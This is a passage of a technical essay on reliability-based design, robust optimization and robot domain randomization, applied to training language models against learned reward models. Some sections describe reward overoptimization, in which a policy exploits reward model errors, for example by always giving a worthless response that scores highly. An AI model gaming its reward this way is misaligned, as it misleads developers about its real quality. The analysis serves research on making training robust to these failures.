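Suppose a beam's strength has a mean of 150 kilonewtons and a standard deviation of 15, and its load has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. If both are normally distributed and independent, the strength minus the load is normal with mean 50 and standard deviation √(15² + 20²) = 25. The beam fails when this difference falls below zero, which is 2 standard deviations below its mean. This distance, measured in standard deviations, is the *reliability index* β. The probability of failure is Φ(−β), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, so an index of 2 means a probability of about 2.3 percent.

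This assumes the engineer calculates the mean strength correctly. If the calculation has an error with mean zero and standard deviation 15, the standard deviation of the difference rises to √(15² + 20² + 15²) = 29.2, and the probability of failure rises to 4.3 percent.

The European building code sets a standard target index of 3.8 over 50 years, which corresponds to a failure probability of about 7 in 100,000. *Reliability based structural design* (Vrouwenvelder, 2014) reports that the target rises to 4.3 where failure would have severe consequences and falls to 3.3 where the consequences would be minor. An index of 3.8 requires a mean strength of 100 plus 3.8 standard deviations of the difference.

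| | No model error | Model error of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of strength minus load | 25 | 29.2 |
| Index at a mean strength of 150 | 2.00 | 1.71 |
| Probability of failure | 2.3% | 4.3% |
| Mean strength needed for an index of 3.8 | 195 | 211 |

An engineer who overlooked the model error would choose 195, and the beam would be about eight times as likely to fail as intended.

All beams built from the same calculation share its error. If the calculation overstates strength by 15 kilonewtons, 8.1 percent of the original beams fail, and if it understates strength by the same amount, only 0.5 percent fail. The 4.3 percent is an average over the errors the engineer considers possible. Vrouwenvelder accepts this and treats the probability as a degree of belief, so engineers can combine epistemic and aleatory uncertainty in one decision and update the probability after an inspection.

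### The first-order reliability method

Real limit states depend on many variables, often with other distributions, and each evaluation of g may need a finite-element run. Engineers commonly use the *first-order reliability method* (FORM), which has three steps.

1. Convert each variable to a standard normal one by matching percentiles, so that a load at its 98th percentile becomes 2.05, for example.
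2. Search for the point closest to the origin at which the structure fails. With n variables, each step of this search takes about n + 1 evaluations of g.
3. Take the distance to that point as β, and Φ(−β) as the probability of failure.

The closest failing point is also the most likely one, because the probability density of standard normal variables falls with distance from the origin. For the first beam, strength and load are both 132 at this point. The strength is 1.2 standard deviations below its mean and the load is 1.6 above, so the point's distance from the origin is √(1.2² + 1.6²) = 2. FORM replaces the limit state with a flat surface through this point. If the limit state is flat, the calculated failure probability is exact, because standard normal variables have the same distribution in every direction, so the probability depends only on the distance to the surface.

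Vrouwenvelder describes three ways FORM can go wrong. The search may not converge, it may settle on a failing point that is not the closest, or the limit state may be too curved for the flat approximation. Engineers notice when the search doesn't converge, but they may miss the other two. *Reliability-based design optimization using kriging surrogates and subset simulation* (Dubourg, Sudret and Bourinet, 2011) gives the example of a short column under compression and bending. A design optimized with FORM had a reliability index of 3.38 according to FORM but 3.19 according to simulation, so it was about twice as likely to fail as FORM indicated.

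### Searching for the cheapest reliable design

An optimizer that uses only average values removes material until the structure is exactly at the limit state. For the short column, it chose a cross-section of 258 by 500 millimeters, which fails half the time. When Dubourg and colleagues required a reliability index of at least 3, the optimizer chose 379 by 547 millimeters, which is about 60 percent more area and gives an index of 3.3. The index ended above the minimum because their cost function also included the expected cost of a failure.

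The direct way to run such a search is a *double loop*, in which an outer loop proposes designs and an inner loop estimates each one's probability of failure. Estimating a probability of 7 in 100,000 to within about 10 percent by random sampling takes some 1.4 million evaluations, and the search repeats this for every design. Moustapha and Sudret (2019), in *Surrogate-assisted reliability-based design optimization*, put the total at 10⁸ to 10⁹ evaluations with plain random sampling and 10⁴ to 10⁵ with more advanced sampling. Using FORM in the inner loop takes less computation but introduces its own errors.

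*Sequential optimization and reliability assessment* (SORA) separates the two loops. It first optimizes the design with average values, which for the beam gives a mean strength of 100. It then looks for the worst combination of strength and load at the target distance of 3.8 from the origin, which is a strength 34.2 below its mean and a load 60.8 above its mean. In the next round the design must survive this combination, so the mean strength must be at least 100 + 60.8 + 34.2 = 195. The beam needs only one such correction because its limit state is flat. For a curved limit state, SORA alternates between the two steps until the design stops changing. Moustapha and Sudret warn that early errors can send such methods in the wrong direction, especially if the first design is far from the best one.

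### Surrogates near the limit state

A surrogate can replace g in the inner loop. It only has to predict the sign of g, which determines whether a design fails, so large errors far from the limit state do no harm if the sign is right. Dubourg and colleagues use this to save simulator runs. They fit a Gaussian process (also called *kriging*) to a few runs and calculate the reliability index with the predicted values of g, then with those values raised by about two standard deviations, and then with them lowered by the same amount. If the three indices differ by more than 0.1, they run the simulator at more points near the predicted limit state and refit the surrogate. They use the same surrogate for every design in the search.

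For the short column, this took 140 evaluations of g, compared with 19 million for the same search without a surrogate. For a simpler buckling problem, it took 20 evaluations instead of about 4 million. Both problems have only a few uncertain variables.

*High-dimensional reliability-based design optimization using stochastic emulators* (Moustapha and Sudret, 2026) optimizes a truss with four bar diameters to choose and 330 uncertain quantities, most of which describe how two loads vary over 50 years. A Gaussian process fitted in all 334 dimensions led to designs with a median cost about 35 percent below that of the true optimum. At the true optimum, where the probability of failure is 1 percent, the Gaussian process predicted almost no chance of failure. The search had again exploited a model error, this time in the predicted spread of outcomes.

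To fix this, they fit a model that takes only the four diameters as inputs and predicts the whole distribution of g for each design. With 500 runs, the better of two such models came within 4 percent of the optimal cost. The other was still off by 18 percent, and more runs did not reliably improve it.

### From a target index to partial factors

Few engineers calculate a reliability index for an ordinary building. They use the partial factors in a code, which the code's committee derives from a target index, β. *Safety Factors* (Sørensen and Toft, 2014) describes a simplified derivation that the European and international standards use. For normally distributed variables, it sets the design value of a strength 0.8β standard deviations below its mean and the design value of the main load 0.7β standard deviations above its mean.

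With a target of 3.8, the beam's design load is 100 + 0.7 × 3.8 × 20 = 153, which is the mean load multiplied by a load factor of 1.53. Its mean strength must then be at least 153 + 0.8 × 3.8 × 15 = 199. The strength that 95 percent of such beams exceed is 174, and dividing this by 153 gives a material factor of 1.14. An engineer can apply these two factors without using any probabilities, and the resulting mean strength is slightly higher than the 195 from the full calculation.

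To calibrate a whole code, the committee defines a set of typical structures, calculates each one's reliability index β_j under a given set of factors, and adjusts the factors to minimize the weighted sum of (β_j − β_target)². *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes* (Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen, 2023) tested the current European factors on 810 design cases. Under the simplest of the three permitted rules for combining loads, the average index was 3.74, close to the target of 3.8. But individual cases ranged from 2.4 to 4.5, equivalent to failure probabilities from 1 in 120 to 1 in 290,000.

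Most of this spread comes from using the same factor of 1.5 for all variable loads. When Köhler and colleagues allowed separate factors, the best values were 1.60 for people and furniture, 1.94 for wind and 2.35 for snow. The factor for permanent loads fell from 1.35 to 1.19, and the standard deviation of the index fell from 0.46 to 0.24.

### What the probability leaves out

Hansson's warning that extreme values are hard to estimate applies to these probabilities. Suppose the load on the beam with a mean strength of 195 keeps the same mean and standard deviation but follows a Gumbel distribution, which engineers often use for yearly maximum wind loads. The beam's probability of failure is then about 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 14,000. The choice of distribution also affects which design the optimizer picks. In another of Moustapha and Sudret's examples, a building frame in an earthquake, assuming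 a normal distribution for the frame's response raised the cost of the chosen design by about 13 percent.

The calculation also omits anything left out of g. Vrouwenvelder notes that forgotten or underestimated hazards matter more than unforeseeable ones, and that methods for predicting human error are still far from usable in a reliability analysis. Engineers use quality assurance to deal with design mistakes. To deal with unforeseen damage, they make structures robust enough that a local failure doesn't bring down the whole structure. Vrouwenvelder also sets aside deliberate acts such as terrorism, because attackers usually aim for a load greater than the structure's strength.

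Engineers who defend the method reply that the index is a basis for comparison, not a forecast. Sørensen and Toft stress that a target index is closely tied to the probability distributions used with it, and that a committee can choose the target to match the reliability of existing codes. If everyone uses the same distributions, an error in the tails affects the target and the new design in much the same way. Köhler and colleagues likewise place little weight on the absolute values of their indices and more on the differences between cases. They add that nobody has reported more failures in countries whose rules give lower indices.

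This reply is persuasive for buildings because decades of experience with standing structures support the target. It is weaker for a new kind of structure, and weaker still for a language model trained against a reward model, because there is no comparable record for calibrating the target.

### Training on the worst responses

A policy can write many responses to one prompt, and ordinary training maximizes their average score. Developers can instead maximize a low quantile of the scores. This is closely related to limiting the probability of failure, since a failure probability of at most 10 percent means the 10 percent quantile of g is at least zero. A quantile does not measure how bad the outcomes below it are, so most researchers use the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes.

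Suppose a policy has ten equally likely responses, of which nine score 5 and one scores −5. The average is 4, and the CVaR for the worst fifth is (−5 + 5)/2 = 0. If the worst response scored −50, the 20 percent quantile would still be 5, but the CVaR would fall to −22.5. For training, developers can write the CVaR of a score r as

CVaR_α = max over η of [η − E[max(η − r, 0)]/α].

The derivative of the bracket with respect to η is 1 − P(r < η)/α. This is zero when a fraction α of the responses score below η, so the best η is the α-quantile of r. The training software can adjust η together with the policy.

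*Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) introduced CVaR into training language models with a reward model. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), Liu, Wu and colleagues used this method to train policies at several values of α, mainly with a very small model (70 million parameters). The table compares policies trained on the worst 10 percent and the worst 90 percent of responses. Higher scores are better.

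| Task | Scored on | Trained on worst 10% | Trained on worst 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harmful answers | Worst 20% | 8.48 | 5.57 |
| | Worst 80% | 9.14 | 8.74 |
| Writing positive film reviews | Worst 20% | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| | Worst 80% | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Avoiding toxic text | Worst 20% | −0.105 | −0.292 |
| | Worst 80% | −0.086 | −0.094 |

Training on the worst cases clearly improved results for those cases on the two safety tasks, with no loss across the broader range. The film review results varied too much between runs to confirm a trade-off. Liu and colleagues also trained a single policy that takes α as an input, so that users can choose how cautious it is. For the worst 20 percent on the first task, it scored 8.54, although its training had not included that value of α.

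However, these scores come from learned reward and cost models, and CVaR does not protect against errors in them. Suppose a policy finds a worthless response that the reward model scores at 9, and always gives that response. Its CVaR is then 9 at every α, so the policy looks perfectly reliable. CVaR over responses accounts for variation in what the policy writes, much as the first beam calculation accounts for variation in load and strength. It leaves out model error, which nearly doubled the probability of failure in the beam example.

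Liu and colleagues used a separate language model as a judge. It rated their policy far above untrained ones and roughly level with the best policies trained for a single α. But it did not compare a policy trained on the worst 10 percent with one trained on the worst 90 percent, so its ratings don't show whether the gains in the table would hold under a different judge.

### Limiting the probability of harm

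A *chance constraint* limits how often something goes wrong. In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) apply one while fine-tuning a language model on new examples. They use 5,000 prompts that have safe answers, and allow the negative log-probability of the safe answer to rise more than 0.1 above its value before fine-tuning on at most 5 percent of the prompts.

A count of violations changes in jumps, so training can't follow its gradient. Entesari and Fazlyab replace the count with the average of max(1 + 10(Δ − 0.1), 0), where Δ is the rise for one prompt. This term is at least 1 for every violation, so keeping the average below 0.05 keeps the share of violations below 5 percent. The average is stricter than the count, because a prompt with a rise of 0.6 counts as six. At each step, the software checks whether the planned update would push the average up too fast and, if it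 would, makes the smallest change to the update that prevents this.

In a test of the method, half of the fine-tuning examples were harmful. After a 4-billion-parameter model was fine-tuned with the constraint to classify the sentiment of film reviews, a classifier labelled 34.0 percent of its responses to 700 test prompts as harmful, compared with 54.6 percent without the constraint and 35.0 percent before fine-tuning. The constraint reduced accuracy on the sentiment task only from 97.3 to 95.7 percent, but on grade-school mathematics it reduced accuracy from 63.3 to 26.7 percent. Two existing methods without a chance constraint kept harmful responses to about 36 and 37 percent on the sentiment task, so the constraint's advantage over them was small.

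The model still gave harmful responses to a third of the test prompts because the 5 percent limit applies to deterioration from the starting model, measured on fixed answers. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest scoring the model's own responses with a reward model instead, but leave this to future work.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, limit a different probability, the chance of releasing a policy whose average cost is too high. Their method, HC-RLHF, trains a policy under a tightened cost limit and then tests it on prompts held back from training. It releases the policy only if an upper confidence bound on the average cost is within the limit. Suppose the limit is 0 and the test responses have an average cost of −0.10 with a standard deviation of 2. With 1,000 responses, the 95 percent bound is −0.10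 + 1.645 × 2/√1,000, or just above 0, and the method returns no policy. With 2,000 responses, the bound is −0.03, and the policy passes. The 95 percent bound limits the chance of releasing a policy that is too costly on average to 5 percent, but this is not the chance that a response is harmful, and the cost is still the output of a learned model.

Very rare failures are a further problem because they seldom occur during training. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, point out that a model in use may answer billions of queries, so even a one-in-a-million failure matters. At that rate, a billion queries would produce about a thousand failures. Reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad response only when the policy generates it, which happens less often as the policy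 improves.

Zhao and colleagues therefore train a second language model to find low-scoring responses that the policy might still write, and then lower the policy's probability of writing them. Structural engineers similarly concentrate their simulations on the failure region. In a small test, a model completed the phrase "This man is a" with up to two tokens, so the researchers could calculate the exact probability that it would produce a word from a list of mostly swear words. Ordinary reinforcement learning soon stopped reducing this probability, while the new method brought it much lower with nearly the same average reward. Because the word list is separate from the reward model, this is a real failure probability, though for a very simple kind of failure. The method would not find bad responses that the reward model scores highly.

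### What a failure probability for rewards would require

A developer could define a failure as a response whose true value is below some threshold t. A response with score r then fails if the reward model overestimates its value by more than r − t. Calculating the probability of failure requires the distribution of the reward model's error among the responses that the optimized policy writes.

A developer who ignores shrinkage can greatly underestimate the probability of failure. In the shrinkage example from the first section, true values and errors are both standard normal. If failure means a true value below zero and a response scores 3.5, a developer who knows only that errors have a standard deviation of 1 would calculate an index of 3.5 and a failure probability of about 1 in 4,300. After shrinkage, the true value of such a response averages 1.75 with a standard deviation of 0.71,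 which gives an index of 2.5 and a failure probability of about 1 in 150.

Engineers have an easier task because they can measure loads and strengths once and use the same distributions for every candidate design. The wind doesn't change when they make a beam thinner, but a reward model's errors can change with every round of training as the policy learns to write new kinds of responses. In this respect, optimization resembles the deliberate acts that Vrouwenvelder leaves out, even though it isn't meant to cause a failure.

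A developer would also need to know which errors occur together. If a reward model overrates one kind of response, a policy that has learned to produce that kind may fail on thousands of prompts, and a failure probability for each response would not show this. A developer could estimate the error distribution from an ensemble of reward models, but only if the models disagree where they are wrong. Finally, because the scores have an arbitrary offset, the threshold t needs a definition that doesn't depend on it.

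For now, developers can estimate failure probabilities with some confidence only where they can detect failures without the reward model, for example by checking outputs against a word list or running a program's tests. Elsewhere, a reliability index for a policy would mostly reflect assumptions about the reward model's errors. Such assumptions are acceptable in a building code because many structures have stood for a long time, but reward models have no comparable record.

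## Optimizing for the worst plausible model

Limiting the probability of failure requires a probability distribution for every uncertain quantity, but engineers often know only a range. A supplier may guarantee that a spring's stiffness is within 5 percent of the stated value without giving any idea of how often it is off by 4 percent. *Robust optimization* needs only the range. The engineer defines an *uncertainty set* U, which contains every version of the model that the data do not rule out, and picks the design x whose worst result over the set is best:

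minimize over x the largest value of f(x, u) for u in U.

Here f is the cost of the design and u is one version of the model. Each constraint, such as a stress limit, must hold for every u in U.

Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, in *Robust Optimization*, list three assumptions of this formulation: the engineer must fix the design before learning the true u, cannot tolerate a violated constraint for any u in the set, and accepts no responsibility for what happens if u lies outside it.

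### Small errors in linear programs

A *linear program* minimizes a weighted sum of variables under constraints that limit other weighted sums of the same variables. Its solution normally lies at a corner of the permitted region, where several constraints are met with no margin, so a small error in a coefficient can make the solution violate them.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, measured how badly small data errors can make an optimal solution violate its constraints. They solved 90 linear programs from NETLIB, a public collection of test problems, and then changed the coefficients that looked like measurements by up to 0.01 percent. In 13 of the 90, the original solution violated some constraint by more than 50 percent of its required value. In one program, PILOT4, the largest violation was 210,000 percent.

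Another constraint in PILOT4 shows how this happens. It requires one exactly known quantity to exceed the sum of seven other terms by at least 23.4. At the optimum, the quantity is about 104,958 and the sum is about 104,935. The seven terms have coefficients such as 8.598819, which nobody is likely to know to seven digits. If each coefficient is off by 0.1 percent, the sum can be off by 105, or 450 percent of the required margin. With random errors of up to 0.1 percent, the solution breaks this constraint half the time, and the average violation is 125 percent of that margin.

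Making the solutions robust worsened the objective value surprisingly little. Protecting against errors of 0.1 percent worsened it by less than 1 percent in every program, and protecting against errors of 1 percent worsened it by up to 10 percent in some. This is probably because many solutions are almost as good as the best one, and few of them depend on large terms canceling so exactly.

The same thing happens with physical designs. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002), in *Robust optimization*, designed an arm made of thin bars to be as stiff as possible under one particular load. A stray load 1 percent as large made the arm's compliance, a measure of how much it deforms, 17 times higher than under the intended load. They then optimized the arm for the worst load in a set that included stray loads up to 10 percent as large as the intended one. The new arm was 0.2 percent less stiff under the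 intended load, and its compliance stayed within 0.3 percent of the original optimum for every load in the set.

### Choosing the size of the set

The simplest uncertainty set gives each coefficient its own interval and lets all of them take their worst values together. This is often too cautious, since independent errors rarely all point in the harmful direction. An *ellipsoidal* set excludes such extreme combinations and requires each constraint to hold with a margin of Ω standard deviations of its total error. If the errors are normally distributed, the chance of violating a given constraint is at most e^(−Ω²/2).

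Ben-Tal and Nemirovski compared the two sets on an antenna made of 40 rings. The designer chooses how strongly to amplify each ring so that reception strength is between 0.9 and 1 from the intended directions and as low as possible from the rest. The table shows the strongest unwanted reception. Both robust designs allow for amplification errors of 0.1 percent.

| Design | No errors | Errors up to 0.1% | Errors up to 2% |
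|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary optimum | 0.018 | 97 to 536 | 2,469 to 11,552 |
| Robust, ellipsoidal set | 0.065 | 0.065 to 0.066 | 0.066 to 0.071 |
| Robust, intervals | 0.110 | 0.110 | 0.108 to 0.115 |

The ordinary optimum has the best calculated performance but is useless in practice because, like the PILOT4 solution, it relies on huge contributions canceling almost perfectly. The ellipsoidal design receives about 40 percent less unwanted signal than the interval design and is nearly as stable.

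In *The Price of Robustness* (2004), Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed a simpler way to adjust how cautious a solution is. Their *budget of uncertainty*, Γ, is the number of coefficients in a constraint that may take their worst values at the same time. The problem remains a linear program, so it is still quick to solve.

Suppose a drone has 140 watt-hours of energy and must survey as many hectares as possible in two large fields. Field A should take 2 watt-hours per hectare but could take 5, because it is exposed to wind. Field B should take 3 but could take 4. If the plan covers a hectares of A and b of B, a budget of Γ = 1 requires both 5a + 3b ≤ 140 and 2a + 4b ≤ 140. The total area is largest when both constraints hold with equality, at a = 10 and b = 30.

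| Γ | Hectares of A and B | Total area | Energy if both estimates are right | Only A's is wrong | Only B's is wrong | Both are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 and 0 | 70 | 140 | 350 | 140 | 350 |
| 1 | 10 and 30 | 40 | 110 | 140 | 140 | 170 |
| 2 | 0 and 35 | 35 | 105 | 105 | 140 | 140 |

With Γ = 1, the best plan splits the flight so that a wrong estimate affects only part of it. If both estimates are wrong, that plan needs 21 percent more energy than the drone has.

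Bertsimas and Sim also prove that a constraint with n uncertain coefficients fails with probability at most e^(−Γ²/2n) if the errors are independent and symmetric. For n = 100 and a budget Γ of 30, this bound is about 1 percent. A strong wind over the whole farm would break the independence assumption, because it would make both of the drone's estimates wrong together.

### Taguchi's robust design

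Engineers also use "robust" for a design whose performance hardly changes when conditions vary. The Japanese engineer Genichi Taguchi developed methods for finding such designs. In a well-known case from the 1950s, the Ina tile company's kiln was hotter in some places than in others, so tiles came out in different sizes. Engineers changed the clay mixture so that tile size depended less on temperature, rather than rebuilding the kiln.

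In Taguchi's method, engineers test each design under a planned set of disturbances and summarize the results in a *signal-to-noise ratio*. For a quantity y that should be small, the ratio is −10 log₁₀ of the average of y², and a higher ratio is better. Suppose one bracket bends by 1 millimeter in nine of ten conditions and by 4 millimeters in the tenth, while another bends by 2.2 millimeters in all ten. The first bracket has the higher ratio, because its average square is 2.5 and the second's is 4.84. An engineer optimizing for the worst case would instead choose the second, which never bends by more than 2.2 millimeters.

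Taguchi's approach mainly addresses aleatory uncertainty. It works well if the tests include the disturbances that occur in service. If engineers run the tests on a simulator, the simulator's errors carry over to the signal-to-noise ratio.

*Distributionally robust optimization* lies between optimizing for the average and optimizing for the worst case. The engineer specifies a family of probability distributions and picks the design with the best worst-case average across the family. This is ordinary optimization of an average if the family has only one member, and robust optimization if it contains every distribution over the set U. The conditional value at risk from the previous section is also a special case, because averaging over the worst fifth of outcomes gives the same result as letting an opponent multiply the probability of any outcome by up to five, as long as the probabilities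 still sum to one.

### Robots trained in simulators

Training a robot in a simulator is probably the engineering problem closest to training a language model against a reward model. In both cases, reinforcement learning searches for a policy that scores highly under a flawed model. A robot's policy is the rule that turns sensor readings into motor commands. The most common remedy in robotics is *domain randomization*, which varies the simulator's friction, masses, delays or visual appearance throughout training so that the policy can't rely on one set of values.

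Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, define the error that remains when training uses only n randomly drawn simulators. Let J(θ) be the average score of policy θ over the whole distribution of simulators, and Ĵₙ(θ) its average over the n simulators used in training. The *simulation optimization bias* is

E[max over θ of Ĵₙ(θ)] − max over θ of J(θ),

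which is never negative. It is the optimizer's curse with policies as the options and the choice of simulators as the source of error.

Suppose floors are slippery or rough with equal probability. A policy tuned to one kind of floor scores 10 on it and 0 on the other, and a compromise policy scores 6 on both. The compromise has the best average over the whole distribution, at 6. With one simulator, training always finds a policy that scores 10 in it, so the bias is 4. With two simulators, the floors match half the time, so the best training score averages (10 + 6)/2 = 8 and the bias is 2. With three simulators, the bias is 1.5.

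The bias can't be computed exactly for a real robot, so Muratore and colleagues estimate a related quantity. They train a candidate policy, then continue training copies of it on fresh sets of simulators. If the copies do much better than the candidate on those simulators, the candidate has overfitted. They repeat the procedure with more simulators until an upper confidence bound on this performance gap falls below a chosen threshold.

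Tests of the method used two laboratory machines, one that balances a ball on a tilting plate and one that balances a pole on a moving cart. Policies trained on a single simulator solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real machines they failed in 38 of 40 trials with the ball and all 10 with the pole. Policies trained with randomization mostly succeeded on the real machines.

*Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) reports the same pattern. In simulation, a policy trained without randomization survived 95 percent of runs, compared with 91 percent for a policy trained with it. On the real bicycle, policies trained without randomization caused strong vibrations and an immediate fall. Performance in the simulator therefore did not predict which policy would work on the real bicycle.

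Wider randomization helps only up to a point. *AffordSim* (2026) trained policies in simulation to put a banana on a plate, then tested them on a real robot with the banana placed somewhere in a 10-centimeter window. The best policy succeeded in 1 of 10 trials when trained without varying the banana's position, and in 3, 4, 5 and 4 trials when trained with windows of 10, 15, 20 and 30 centimeters. The drop from 5 to 4 is too small to show a decline, and the wider windows also came with more training examples, so the experiment mostly shows a plateau.

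*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) reports a clearer loss. The error in a humanoid's forward speed was 0.20 meters per second with moderate ranges, 0.27 with wide ones and 0.35 with narrow ones. The wide ranges made the policy cautious even under normal conditions.

The choice of which quantities to vary also matters. In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026), changing the camera position and table height during training improved real-world success more than changing the lighting or background did, and varying everything together worked best.

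Most domain randomization maximizes the average score over simulators. He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, describe two stricter versions, one that trains on the fraction of simulators where the policy scores worst and one that trains a second policy to push the robot off balance. They conclude that these versions help when real conditions are unknown and failure has serious consequences, but otherwise reduce performance needlessly. They surveyed 232 works and found no independent replication that met their definition, so individual success rates deserve some skepticism.

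### The worst reward function that fits the data

For a language model, the uncertainty set R can contain every reward function that explains the preference data nearly as well as the best-fitting one. Training then maximizes the policy's reward under whichever function in R is worst for it. Because reward scores have an arbitrary offset, the objective compares the policy with the reference policy. It is to maximize over π the smallest value, for r in R, of

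E_π[r] − E_ref[r] − β·KL(π, π_ref),

where the first two terms are the average rewards of the two policies and β is the weight of the KL penalty.

The reference policy scores zero for every r, so the best policy scores at least zero. If the true reward function is in R, the trained policy is therefore at least as good as the reference policy on average. Ordinary training against one reward model does not guarantee this.

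For a single function r, the best policy π_r is again proportional to π_ref·e^(r/β). Substituting this into the objective gives β ln E_ref[e^(r/β)] − E_ref[r], which equals β·KL(π_ref, π_r), the divergence averaged over the reference policy's responses. For a set R, the robust policy is the ordinary best policy for a weighted average of the functions in R, with the weights chosen so that this policy is as close as possible to the reference policy.

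Suppose responses A and B are equally likely under the reference policy, β = 1, and the data show that A is better than B by 0.5 to 2 points. The robust policy treats the difference as 0.5 and chooses A 62 percent of the time. A policy trained on a difference of 2 would choose A 88 percent of the time.

This differs from giving each response its lowest score from any model in an ensemble. Suppose one reward model scores responses A and B at 4 and 0, and another scores them at 0 and 4. Each response's lowest score is 0. But a policy that gives each response half the time averages 2 under both models, just as the drone's split flight protects it against one wrong estimate.

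In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024), Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues train a policy for the worst case across a family of reward models. The policy learns to reproduce the differences in the models' scores between responses, so training needs no reinforcement learning. The family only has to include one reasonable approximation of people's preferences. Policies trained on a family were more robust to shifts in the distribution of preference labels.

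### Pessimism without a reward model

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It inverts the formula for π_r to score each response as β ln(π/π_ref), and adjusts the policy until these scores fit the comparisons. DPO also overoptimizes, because it treats these scores as correct even where the data are sparse.

Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, split the comparisons into separate subsets and train one policy on each. The combined policy gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest probability that any of the policies gives it, after an adjustment for each prompt. To sample exactly, the software draws a response from one policy and accepts it with a probability equal to the lowest value divided by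 that policy's own value. This takes longer when the policies disagree, so the larger experiments used a faster approximation that combines the policies token by token.

In the proof, the amount of data the method needs to match a comparison policy π* depends on a coefficient: the average of π*(y)/π_data(y) over responses y drawn from π*, where π_data is the distribution that produced the training responses. If π* always gives a response that makes up 1 percent of the data, the coefficient is 100. For ordinary DPO, the corresponding coefficient is the largest value over all policies. If some response appears once in a million examples, a policy that always gives it has a coefficient of a million, so DPO's coefficient is at least that large.

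However, the proof treats every response as a separate item, and the bound on the policy's shortfall also grows with the number of possible responses. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows about 6 × 10⁴⁴ different ten-token responses. The theorem explains why pessimism helps, but its bound gives no usable figure for a language model.

In the experiments, ordinary DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for a few passes through the data and then dropped sharply. With the pessimistic method, it rose and stayed level. That method used three subsets of the data for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and two for the 7-billion-parameter models. More subsets made the 7-billion-parameter models worse because each policy then had less data. At their best points, the pessimistic policies won 76.1 percent of comparisons for Llama and 87.2 percent for Mistral, while the better of two earlier pessimistic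 methods reached 70.7 and 82.8 percent.

These win rates come from AlpacaEval 2, which uses another language model as the judge, so they have the same weakness as a gold reward. Splitting the data reveals only errors that differ between subsets, so it doesn't protect against a bias that all raters share.

### Sets that are too narrow or too wide

Worst-case optimization can fail when the set of plausible models doesn't include the true one. In the example with responses A and B, suppose A is actually 1 point worse than B, but every reward model in the set scores A 0.5 to 2 points higher. The robust policy still favors A and ends up worse than the reference policy.

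Robots run into this problem when the simulator lacks the relevant physics, because varying the parameters of an equation does not add a missing term. Muratore and colleagues saw a larger gap between simulation and reality on the cart than on the plate, and attributed it to effects they had not modeled, such as wear on a plastic gear. According to He and Xu, randomizing masses and friction was not enough for an early four-legged robot, and developers first had to improve the model of its motors. For cloth, policies trained with randomization succeeded about 90 percent of the time on the easiest task but only 40 to 47 percent on diagonal folding and hanging.

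A set can also be so wide that the safest choice is to change nothing. If the plausible difference between A and B runs from −0.5 to 2, the range includes zero, so the robust policy stays at 50 percent. The same problem arises on a larger scale if R contains every reward function that fits the comparisons, without any assumption that similar responses deserve similar scores. A response that nobody compared could then be arbitrarily good or bad. Raising or lowering its probability risks a large loss, so the robust policy leaves it unchanged. This applies to nearly all possible responses. In robotics, Muratore and colleagues similarly warn that an unrestricted adversary can create situations in which the robot never succeeds and so learns nothing.

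Engineers narrow the set of plausible models by measuring. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends identifying the important dynamics as accurately as practical and randomizing only what remains uncertain. *Physical AI* (2026) adds that a range containing the true value is of little use if training almost never samples near that value. A robot can also narrow the set while it moves. He and Xu describe a four-legged robot that estimated the properties of its surroundings from its recent motion and adapted within a fraction of a second.

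Developers of language models have fewer ways to do this. They can collect more comparisons between responses or assume that similar responses deserve similar scores, but that assumption may be false for the unusual responses that optimization produces. A language model also usually gets no signal of the true reward as it writes, whereas a robot can detect with its sensors that it is slipping.

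## Penalizing predictions the model is unsure about

Robust optimization requires an explicit set of plausible models. A simpler form of caution lowers each prediction according to its own uncertainty, so that a well-supported prediction can beat a slightly higher one that is mostly guesswork. The resulting score is the *lower confidence bound*,

L(x) = μ(x) − κσ(x),

where μ(x) is the predicted value of design x, σ(x) is the standard deviation of the prediction's error, and κ sets the degree of caution. Choosing the option with the highest L is a common form of *pessimism*.

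### The lower confidence bound in engineering

Engineers often take σ from a Gaussian process surrogate. Before running the simulator, they assume that every design's value has mean m and standard deviation s, and that the values of two designs have correlation ρ. If they simulate one design and get the value y, the surrogate predicts m + ρ(y − m) for the other, with standard deviation σ = s√(1 − ρ²). For a close neighbor with ρ = 0.9, σ is 0.44s. For a distant design with ρ = 0, it is still s.

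For quantities that should be small, such as stress, engineers add the uncertainty instead of subtracting it. Suppose a surrogate predicts a stress of 220 megapascals for one wing, with a standard deviation of 20, and 235 for another, with a standard deviation of 5. With κ = 2, the cautious estimates are 260 and 245, so engineers would choose the second wing. If they added the same margin to both predictions, they would choose the first.

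The main argument for the lower confidence bound is a guarantee on the chosen design. Let f(x) be the true value, and suppose that it lies within κσ(x) of the prediction for every design. Let x_L be the design with the highest lower bound and x* the truly best one. Then

f(x_L) ≥ L(x_L) ≥ L(x*) ≥ f(x*) − 2κσ(x*).

The limit on the shortfall therefore depends only on the uncertainty at the best design. If an engineer picks the design with the highest prediction, the limit, by the same reasoning, is κσ(x*) plus κσ at the chosen design. The second term can be very large, because a search for high predictions tends to end where the surrogate has little data.

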